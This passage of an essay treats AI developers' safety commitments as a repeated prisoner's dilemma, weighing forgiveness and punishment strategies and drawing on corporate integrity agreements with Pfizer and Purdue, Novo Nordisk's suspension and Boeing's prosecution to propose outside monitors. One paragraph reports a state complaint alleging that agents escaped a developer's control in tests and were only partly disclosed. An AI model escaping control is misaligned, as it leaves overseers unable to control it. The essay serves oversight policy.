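The best value of q depends on four payoffs. Let T be what a developer gets by dropping its safeguard alone (5), R what each gets if both keep it (3), P what each gets if both drop it (1), and S what a developer gets if only its rival drops it (0). Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give Molander's formula as

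q = min{(2R − S − T)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With these payoffs, the two fractions are (6 − 0 − 5)/(3 − 0) = 1/3 and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The smaller is 1/3, so a developer can forgive one breach in three.

The limit of 1/3 removes the gain from cheating once and then cooperating. A developer that does this gets 5 in the first round. In the next round it gets 3 if its rival forgives it, which happens with probability q, and 0 if not, for an expected total of 5 + 3q. An honest developer gets 6 over the same two rounds, so cheating once gets more if q is above 1/3. The limit of 1/2 removes the gain from cheating in every round, which gets an expected 1 + 4q per round and exceeds the honest developer's 3 if q is above 1/2.

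The formula assumes that players care about the future as much as the present. If they give the next round a weight of w = 0.9 relative to the current one, the limit falls from 33% to about 26% by the same reasoning. It reaches zero at w = 2/3, so a rival can't safely forgive a developer that gives the future less weight than that.

With q at 1/3, two generous players need an average of two retaliatory moves to recover from a mistake. Full retaliation lowers the cheat's payoff by 3, so retaliating two times in three lowers it by 2 on average, which just cancels the gain from cheating. Developers could instead impose a penalty of 2 after every breach. This would deter a cheat equally well without leaving the punishment to chance, so developers who committed the same breach would receive the same penalty.

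Generosity works badly among players who nearly always defect. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe a computer experiment by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which 99 random strategies and one close to tit for tat competed, and successful strategies spread. Strategies that nearly always defected did best at first. The strategy close to tit for tat then displaced them, and only after that did a more generous strategy take over, one that cooperated after a defection with probability q near 1/3.

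### Accepting one round of punishment

A developer that knows it made a mistake can help end the cycle of retaliation by not retaliating in turn. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, analyse one such strategy, contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden had proposed. Each player has a good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting against another player in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. A contrite player cooperates unless its own standing is good and the other's is bad.

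In this example, A drops its safeguard by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 | both good |
| 2 | drops by mistake | keeps | 5 | 0 | A bad, B good |
| 3 | keeps | drops | 0 | 5 | both good |
| 4 | keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 | both good |

The punishment in round 3 is the same as in the stick-and-carrot scheme, and cooperation resumes in round 4. Contrite players can also establish themselves among defectors without help. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations that began with a population of constant defectors and a payoff of 5.5 for defecting alone. Contrite tit for tat or a similar strategy took over in 79 of them.

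But contrition fails if players disagree about who is in bad standing. Suppose B wrongly believes that A has dropped its safeguard. B drops its own and thinks this is justified. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates, and the two are soon taking turns retaliating again. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could have started this cycle among rivals, because OpenAI thought it had followed its framework and the Midas Project thought it had not. Contrition therefore works only if someone settles the facts or a developer reports its own error.

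A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift also recovers from misunderstandings. A player using it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After one breach, both players defect for a round and then return to cooperation. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the strategy is stable only if T + wP is less than R + wR. With the developers' payoffs, 5 + w would have to be less than 3 + 3w, which is impossible because w can't exceed 1. The round of mutual defection would also leave the public facing two unguarded models at once.

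### Punishing for a fixed time

Developers can also punish a violation for a set number of rounds, k, and then return to cooperation. If both developers drop their safeguards during the punishment, each loses 2 points a round. This deters a violation that gains 2 points if w + w² + … + wᵏ is at least 1.

| Continuation weight (w) | Rounds of punishment needed (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 |
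| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 5 |
| 0.5 | permanent |

If both sides respond to a violation by dropping the safeguard, neither can do better by keeping it, because dropping it is the best reply to a rival that has dropped its own. That makes the scheme easy to run, but AI developers would do better to keep their safeguards and withhold something else, such as research findings or access to their models, for a fixed time.

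*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which players return to cooperation after the punishment, whatever the other side did during it. This prevents a second mistake from prolonging the punishment, but a developer that ignored the punishment would return on the same terms as one that had reformed. A safer rule would require good conduct before cooperation resumes.

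### What people do when mistakes are common

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers in a Harvard laboratory. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points to give the partner a larger benefit. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game averaged eight rounds. In the main experiment, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this error rate and were told when the computer had changed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

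When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, players cooperated in 32% of rounds, and constant defection earned the most. In the other three versions, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues compared strategies in these versions by estimating how many people used each one and simulating what it would earn against that mix.

| Benefit divided by cost | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Resumed cooperating the round after punishing | Strategy in use that earned most |
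|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 18% | Stop for good after two bad rounds in a row |
| 2.5 | 67% | 33% | Punish for two rounds after two defections in a row |
| 4 | 66% | 32% | Punish for one round after two defections in a row |

All three winning strategies overlook a first defection. Many players said afterwards that they had overlooked a partner's first defection because it was probably an error. In a version with no errors and a benefit of four times the cost, only 42% kept cooperating after a first defection, compared with 66% when one move in eight went wrong. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a replication database, lists one replication, which succeeded.

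The version with a ratio of 2 is nearly the developers' game. Adding one point to each of its payoffs gives their table, except that a lone cooperator gets −1 instead of 0. In this version, the best strategy in use was patient at first and then unforgiving, but a strategy that punished for two rounds and then returned to cooperation earned only 1.6% less.

Unlike AI developers, the players also knew how often errors happened. Without knowing how often its rivals make honest mistakes, a developer can't easily tell whether two breaches in a row are bad luck.

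### When a forgiving player gets exploited

In the AI industry, one company releases a model and the others then react. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which players take turns like this. It compares 26 simple strategies, including one called Forgiver. A player using Forgiver answers a defection by defecting once, then tries cooperating again even if the other side has defected a second time. In the main case, players made errors in 5% of their moves, and successful strategies spread from 10,000 random starting mixtures.

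When cooperation gave the partner twice what the cooperator gave up, a group dominated by Forgiver took over from 33% of starting mixtures. Most of the rest ended with everyone using grim trigger, which never forgives. The share won by Forgiver's group rose to 77% when the partner gained three times what the cooperator gave up, and to 93% at five times. Zagorsky and colleagues also calculated that, in a very long game with a 5% error rate, Forgiver can keep out players who always defect only if the partner gains more than about 2.3 times what the cooperator gives up.

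Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fall just short of this. A developer that always dropped its safeguard against a rival using Forgiver would alternate between 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as it would get by keeping the safeguard, so it would have no reason to stop cheating. Forgiver also does badly where exploiters already dominate, because it keeps offering cooperation that they don't return.

Rivals can therefore forgive more often as the temptation to cheat shrinks. If a law or the demands of large customers cut the payoff for dropping a safeguard alone from 5 to 4, rivals could forgive two breaches in three under Molander's formula, instead of one in three.

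### Does expected forgiveness make the threat empty?

One objection to forgiveness is that a developer can break the norm and count on being forgiven. The Harvard experiment gives this objection some support. A player who defected in the first round and then acted patiently could have taken advantage of other players' patience, though hardly anyone tried this. In the version closest to the developers' game, the best strategy of this type would have earned roughly 5% more than the best cooperative one. In the other two versions with substantial cooperation, the advantage would have been under 1%.

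A punishment can work even if everyone knows it will end, since two rounds are enough to deter a patient developer. The danger is that the punishment never starts. Suppose A and B have both threatened to drop their safeguards for good after any breach, and A then breaks the norm. If they carry out the threat, each gets 1 in every later round. If they agree to forget the breach, each gets 3. B will therefore be tempted to accept when A suggests a fresh start, and if A foresees this, the threat won't deter A from breaking the norm.

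In their 1989 work on renegotiation, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied which agreements survive such conversations. An agreement passes their basic test if it never puts the parties in a situation where they would all prefer to switch to another part of the same agreement. A threat of permanent retaliation fails this test because both developers would rather start the agreement over.

A punishment that lowers A's payoff and raises B's can withstand a proposal to skip it. In round 3 of the contrite example, A gets 0 and B gets 5. If A proposes skipping that round, B refuses because it would get 3 instead of 5. If A is patient, it accepts the punishment, as in the stick-and-carrot scheme. Forgiveness is then predictable, but A must first accept the lower payoff.

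This answers the objection well for two companies that can see each other's breaches. It works less well for the AI industry, even if A compensates B with money or research so that both can keep their safeguards, because others besides B can excuse A from the penalty. A government that wants to use A's model, or customers who depend on it, may lose more from a long penalty than they gain, and they will press for an early return to cooperation.

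Part of what a developer pays to return to cooperation should therefore go to those who would otherwise be tempted to waive the payment. For example, a government could collect a fine, and victims could receive compensation.

Farrell and Maskin's basic test also leaves out the possibility that developers will abandon the whole agreement for a different one. They studied a stricter test that covers this, but it can be impossible to satisfy. This omission is a weakness because AI developers often rewrite their safety frameworks. A public commitment to a government would help, because the developers couldn't then change the terms among themselves.

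### Repeated and concealed breaches

Overlooking a first breach makes sense when mistakes are common, but past breaches should still count for a long time. Suppose B retaliates only after two breaches in a row. A can then drop its safeguard every other round without provoking B, averaging 4 a round while B averages 1.5. B could prevent this by counting breaches over several years, as the American reporting scheme for pilots does when it refuses a second waiver within five years of a violation.

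After a second unrelated breach, rivals should stop giving the developer the benefit of the doubt. They can still resume cooperation, but only if the developer proves that it has changed. Philosophers distinguish between forgiving someone and resuming a relationship with them. A victim can stop pursuing a repeat offender over what he did and still refuse to put herself at risk again. Likewise, a rival could drop its claims against a developer and continue to withhold sensitive research.

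Concealment makes the problem worse, because nobody can forgive a breach they don't know about. Some strategies in the Harvard study were designed to exploit this kind of confusion by cooperating once and then defecting, so that the partner might mistake the defection for an error. Developers can do something similar by describing a deliberate choice as an oversight.

Because a hidden breach may never be discovered, it has to carry a higher penalty than a reported one. If half of hidden breaches are discovered, a developer that reports its own could face slightly less than half the penalty for hiding it and still be better off reporting. The reduced penalty would still have to cancel the developer's gain, so that the breach isn't profitable.

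California's complaint against OpenAI shows why rivals should wait for the facts before they forgive a developer. The state alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only some of the cases in which agents escaped its control in tests. If a court finds that OpenAI hid serious cases, rivals that had already forgiven it based on its public account would have done so without knowing how serious its breaches were. Forgiveness should cover only the breaches that a developer has disclosed, and should end if its account proves false.

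### When the harm or the lead is permanent

If an unsafe model kills people, the developer can't repair the harm, and the main victims can't forgive it. Their relatives can forgive their own loss, but they may disagree about what the dead would have wanted. Some philosophers think certain wrongs are so terrible that nobody should forgive them, while others think even the worst wrongdoer can reform.

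Rivals don't need to settle this to decide whether to work with the developer again. Shutting it out forever could leave it training powerful models without access to the others' safety research, so the public might be safer if it returned. Its return would not cancel any prosecution or compensation.

Everyone should demand better evidence before readmitting a developer if more deaths are possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readmission brings a benefit of 50 whether or not the developer has reformed, and that an unreformed developer will cause harm of 100. Readmission is worthwhile if the chance that the developer has reformed is above 50%. If the harm would be 1,000, the chance has to be above 95%. Even after an honest mistake, the developer should face stricter checks if the same mistake could cause more deaths.

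Forgiveness is hardest to justify when a developer breaks the norm just before it gains a decisive lead. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the race will end before anyone can respond, w, the weight it gives the next round, falls from 0.9 to 0.18. A penalty in that round would then have to exceed 11 points to cancel a gain of 2, and the gain from winning the race could be far larger.

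Hao and colleagues study revision games, in which players prepare their actions before a deadline and only the actions in place at the deadline count. In the retaliation plans they propose, punishment lasts for a fixed share of the remaining time. If that share is half, a breach ten months before the deadline brings five months of punishment, while a breach two months before it brings only one month. The planned level of cooperation also declines as the deadline approaches, because less time is left for punishment. An agreement between AI developers that relied on later retaliation would weaken in the same way, just as the models became most dangerous.

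The response therefore has to come before the developer has the lead. A government could order it to stop training or withhold the model while inspectors examine the suspected breach. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest company loses a few weeks, which is serious in a close race, but others can compensate it. If the suspicion is right, rivals can still forgive a developer that stops, opens its systems and gives up the advantage. They should refuse one that asks for forgiveness while it keeps training, because by the time they learn whether it was sincere, they may be unable to respond.

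## Supervised return: what drug companies and Boeing show

Supervised return lets a wrongdoer keep operating, or regain its standing, on conditions that an outsider checks. It is a middle course between expulsion and forgiveness, for wrongdoers that are too useful to shut out but too unreliable to trust. For example, a council could let the restaurant that served warm meat stay open if the owner paid for an inspector to read its thermometers every week for a year. American health officials have made hundreds of such agreements with drug companies, hospitals and clinics.

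### How a corporate integrity agreement works

Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, buy a large share of the country's medicines. If a company defrauds them, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS-OIG) can exclude it, and the programmes then stop paying for anything it sells. Alternatively, the two can sign a corporate integrity agreement, under which the company accepts supervision and HHS-OIG agrees not to exclude it over the alleged fraud.

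The process often starts with a whistleblower. The Justice Department negotiates a settlement of the fraud claims, usually without an admission of liability, while HHS-OIG separately judges how risky the company is. According to *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements* (2018), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, HHS-OIG officials consider what the company did, how it behaved during the investigation, whether it has tried to improve, and its past record. Since 2014 they have generally sought an agreement with a large company only if the company had cost the programmes at least $1 million or put patients at risk.

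The agreement lasts five years. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009) with the drug company Pfizer shows how detailed the duties can be. Pfizer had to:

- keep a chief compliance officer who reported to the chief executive and did not work under the company's top lawyer or finance chief;
- have each member of the board's audit committee sign a yearly statement that the compliance programme was effective, or explain why they could not;
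- hire outside reviewers to examine its systems and a selection of its dealings, including up to three subjects a year that HHS-OIG chose;
- have compliance staff spend at least 60 full days a year accompanying sales representatives on visits to doctors;
- report a probable violation of the law within 30 days of identifying it.

Pfizer picked and paid the reviewers, but HHS-OIG could reject them or redo their work at Pfizer's expense.

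The agreement also fixed the penalties in advance. Pfizer would owe $2,500 for each day it missed one of the main duties, such as filing a report. If it broke the agreement repeatedly or flagrantly, or ignored a demand for payment, HHS-OIG could exclude it. Pfizer would first have 30 days to fix the problem or show that it was doing so, and could then appeal to an administrative judge. An excluded company has to apply to come back.

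### Why officials seldom exclude a large drug company

HHS-OIG entered into 652 agreements between July 2005 and July 2017. GAO found that over those years HHS-OIG demanded penalties 41 times, with a median penalty of $18,000, and excluded four organisations, none of them drug makers, for failing to keep their agreements. One was a national chain of dental clinics that mainly treated children on Medicaid, and officials sent it five warnings in two years before they excluded it. In 2021 HHS-OIG excluded a small provider for five years after it failed to pay $1.3 million in penalties.

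A clinic's patients can go to other dentists, but a patented drug may have only one supplier. Prosecutors faced this problem in 2009 in their criminal case against Pfizer for illegally marketing the painkiller Bextra. A company convicted of such a crime faces automatic exclusion from Medicare. Prosecutors said that excluding Pfizer would probably destroy it, interrupt patients' medicines and put innocent employees out of work, according to a CNN report quoted by the Slashdot user mindbrane in *The Short Arm of the Law*. They instead charged a subsidiary that had never sold a pill. It pleaded guilty, and officials excluded it from Medicare. Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* adds that the subsidiary was created on the day the two sides agreed to the deal.

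Prosecutors reasonably feared that excluding Pfizer would harm patients, and Pfizer's lawyers could count on that fear. Techdirt doubts this harm, because other companies would probably have taken over Pfizer's products. They might have done so eventually, but patients can't wait for a drug company to be sold.

Officials might therefore deter more with a milder penalty that companies expect them to use. To use invented numbers, if a company would lose 100 from an exclusion and 10 from a temporary ban on new products, a 1% chance of the exclusion is an expected loss of 1, while an 80% chance of the ban is an expected loss of 8.

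### Pfizer and Purdue offend again

Pfizer signed an integrity agreement in May 2004, when it and its subsidiary Warner-Lambert settled claims over the marketing of an epilepsy drug. It signed its 2009 agreement before it had filed its final report under the earlier one. Pfizer paid $1 billion of the $2.3 billion 2009 settlement to resolve civil allegations that it had illegally promoted four drugs and paid kickbacks to doctors, according to HHS (2009). One of the drugs, Lyrica, went on sale in 2005, so any illegal promotion of it before the settlement took place while Pfizer was under supervision. Pfizer admitted some improper promotion of the antibiotic Zyvox but denied the other civil allegations, Healio (2009) reported.

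Bauser's *Marketing unapproved drugs has landed Pfizer in big trouble* counts this as Pfizer's fourth settlement over illegal marketing in seven years. In 2018 Pfizer paid another $23.85 million to resolve claims that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' copays for three of its drugs. It then accepted five more years of supervision, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Agrees To Oversight Of Charitable Assistance Programs In DOJ Settlement*.

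The 2018 case was much smaller and involved a different practice, so the 2009 agreement may have improved how Pfizer's sales staff behaved, but outsiders have little way of knowing. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, says the group asked for the reports on Pfizer's compliance with the 2004 agreement, and that the government withheld many of the most important parts with Pfizer's consent.

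The penalties were also very small for a company of Pfizer's size. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes that the $2.3 billion settlement reportedly equalled less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales. At that rate, about two seconds of sales would cover the $2,500 daily penalty for missing a duty.

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is a clearer failure. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, and Purdue accepted a five-year integrity agreement. In 2020 Purdue itself pleaded guilty to crimes that began in 2007 and continued for a decade, roughly half of it under supervision. It admitted paying doctors to prescribe its pills and falsely telling drug enforcement officials that it had an effective programme to keep the pills off the black market, according to AM 920 The Answer's *OxyContin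 maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. Outside reviewers are supposed to catch such gaps between a company's written programme and what it does.

A federal judge accepted the second plea only in April 2026, apologising to the victims, Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026) reports. She sentenced Purdue to $5.5 billion in penalties. The Justice Department agreed to collect only $225 million of this, to leave more for the states, local governments and others with claims against the company, KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026) explains.

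Purdue dissolved a few days later, under a $7.4 billion settlement with the company and its owners, the Sackler family. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over its factories. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* lists the terms: a board with no connection to Purdue, a ban on marketing opioids, and an independent monitor. Patients who need the drugs can still get them, but the people who broke the law no longer control the supply. Officials could have aimed for this after the first conviction, but it came about only through bankruptcy.

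### Do companies behave better under a monitor?

Pfizer and Purdue might have behaved even worse without supervision, so we can't tell from their records whether supervision works. The best evidence comes from related agreements, in which prosecutors suspend or drop a criminal case if a company reforms. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 such agreements with listed American companies between 2001 and 2019. About a third required the company to pay for an outside monitor who worked on site.

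Researchers compared how violations changed at companies with and without a monitor. Companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there. That is roughly 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, compared with an average of 46 over the whole period. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. The way executives talked about ethics and compliance on investor calls followed the same pattern.

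Prosecutors didn't assign monitors at random, so something else about these companies could explain the difference. But the result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies on the seriousness of the case and the wording of the agreement. They also checked whether regulators had stopped looking at companies that had a monitor, and found that environmental inspectors visited just as often. Monitors' fees came to about 2% of net income. Innovation at the monitored companies, measured by patents, also fell and did not recover. Monitors who stayed longer, or had done the job before, left more lasting changes in how companies approached ethics and compliance.

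The evidence on integrity agreements, which the study did not cover, is thinner. *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* looked at an antipsychotic whose maker, Eli Lilly, settled a federal marketing case in 2009. Doctors kept prescribing it for unapproved uses about as often as the earlier trend would suggest. That is weak evidence about Lilly, because doctors can keep a habit after a company stops encouraging it. Reshma Ramachandran, who co-wrote a 2026 study of kickback penalties, saw "not much change" among repeat offenders, many of which had signed integrity agreements, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). But counting repeat offenders doesn't show how many companies supervision kept from offending again.

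### How Britain's drug makers suspended Novo Nordisk

An industry can also supervise one of its own members. In March 2023 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended Novo Nordisk for two years. The company had sponsored courses that were advertised on LinkedIn and taught health professionals to set up weight-loss services. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group* reports that an appeal board found the courses amounted to a large, disguised campaign for the company's weight-loss drug Saxenda, and that the company had "knowingly paid for" the campaign.

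Novo Nordisk lost its place on the ABPI's board and working groups and its access to the ABPI's briefings, but it still had to obey the industry's code. The ABPI said it would consider full readmission only if audits in late 2023 and 2024 showed "clear, significant, and then sustained improvement". The company also sent the board a progress report every quarter.

The PMCPA, which polices the code, carried out the audits. In April 2024 the ABPI's board acknowledged progress but raised serious concerns about Novo Nordisk's culture, its speed, and whether its global leaders had taken the suspension seriously enough, according to PMCPA (2025). After another audit, the board decided in March 2025 that the company had improved enough and restored its membership. It did so even though the PMCPA had recorded a further breach in 2024, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold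 after two-year suspension*.

The suspension did little direct commercial damage to Novo Nordisk, which launched its blockbuster drug Wegovy in Britain six months into it. But others treated the suspension as a warning. The Royal College of Physicians ended its partnership with the company and returned outstanding grants. A body with weak powers can therefore hurt a wrongdoer beyond its own penalty if its judgment is public and others respect it.

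Industry discipline risks replacing legal enforcement. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* examined PMCPA rulings from 2003 to 2012 and found repeated violations, but no evidence that anyone had referred a case of promotion for unapproved uses to the government regulator for possible prosecution.

### Boeing's second chance, and its third

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors alleged that Boeing had deceived American regulators about a flight-control system later implicated in both crashes. In January 2021 they charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it. They would drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and strengthened its controls against fraud. Boeing would report on its own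 progress, without an independent monitor.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the end of Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put adequate anti-fraud controls in place. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it gave the court too little say over the monitor.

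The two sides reached another deal in May 2025, under a new administration and on easier terms. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for the victims' families, and would no longer have to plead guilty. It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. The finding of breach therefore cost Boeing money but did not lead to a conviction or an independent monitor.

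O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for passengers' safety, but that he had no authority to refuse (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing avoids prosecution as long as it keeps to the 2025 agreement (ch-aviation).

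Many of the families objected that prosecutors had negotiated the 2021 agreement without their knowledge and excluded them again in 2025. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, said the outcome let Boeing "escape criminal justice accountability for killing 346 people", as quoted in Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026). He complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the appeals court ruled the families' challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026.

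The government answered that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. It also said it had sought the families' views for years, and O'Connor found that it had not acted in bad faith. Acquittal was a real risk, since a jury had cleared a former Boeing pilot of related charges in 2022, but Boeing had admitted the underlying facts in the 2021 agreement. Gallo and colleagues point out that companies usually have to make such admissions, which make a conviction highly likely if they break the terms. If prosecutors won't go to trial even when a company has admitted the facts, the next company has little reason to fear breaking its own agreement.

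The Federal Aviation Administration could use its threat more easily because it did not need a jury. After the panel blew off, the agency capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed Boeing's production lines. Under the cap, airlines could keep flying the aircraft they already had, but Boeing had to satisfy inspectors before it could raise production.

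### An AI developer too important to shut out

Businesses, hospitals and governments already depend on frontier models, so officials would hesitate to shut down a leading developer, as they hesitated over Pfizer. But they could follow the aviation regulator's example by leaving released models available, unless the models themselves are dangerous, and requiring an outsider's approval before the next training run or release.

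A government should appoint the monitor and bill the developer. Boeing chose its own consultant, and OpenAI could remove material from the outside report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Both arrangements give a monitor a reason to avoid offending the company. The monitor's staff would need to know how to run models and read their logs, so a government testing institute could lead the work and hire specialists with no ties to rival developers. The monitor should publish a summary of each inspection so that the public isn't left in Public Citizen's position.

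Monitors should test whether safeguards work, not just read the policies that describe them. They could send harmful test requests through every platform where people use a model, which would have exposed Anthropic's missing filters long before the eleven months ended. They could trigger a severe alert at three in the morning to see whether OpenAI's staff pause the activity within 30 minutes, as the company's new rule requires. They should also choose for themselves which training runs to examine, and compare the developer's internal records with its public statements. Each year the developer's directors could sign a statement that the safeguards work, as Pfizer's directors had to.

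Deciding when supervision should end is harder. In the earlier example, one apparent breach cut observers' confidence in a developer from 90% to 47%. Under the same assumptions, it would take four clean rounds in a row to restore confidence to 90%, or eight after two breaches. But Gallo and colleagues found that companies behave better while a monitor is present. If an insincere developer broke the rule in only 10% of supervised rounds, instead of the 50% assumed earlier, a clean round would be weak evidence of sincerity, and 43 would be needed to make up for one breach.

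A regulator can't wait for 43 model releases, but it could reduce supervision in stages, replacing a permanent monitor with surprise inspections that continue for years. A developer that can't predict inspections must either let inspectors see how it normally behaves or behave well all the time. Probation should be measured in releases as well as months, because a developer could otherwise wait it out without releasing anything that tests its promises.

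The agreement should specify the consequences of a second breach from the start, while the developer still needs the deal. A late report could bring a daily penalty set as a share of revenue, so that the amount is significant even for a large developer. A second serious breach could automatically halt the next training run or release until the monitor is satisfied. If the developer knowingly hid a serious danger, a court could replace its leaders or transfer control of its models, as happened with Purdue's factories. An honest error that the developer promptly reports should not count as a second breach, because punishing it would discourage reporting. Aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes for the same reason.

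These terms also have to be enforceable after an election. The Justice Department found Boeing in breach, then dropped the case a year later under a different president, and Gallo and colleagues note that successive administrations have differed sharply in how often they use monitors. A court order would be harder to abandon quietly. California has already asked a court to change how OpenAI works, and any settlement of that case could include a monitor. The judge should hear from those the company harmed before approving a settlement, so that nobody can later dismiss their objections as too early or too late.
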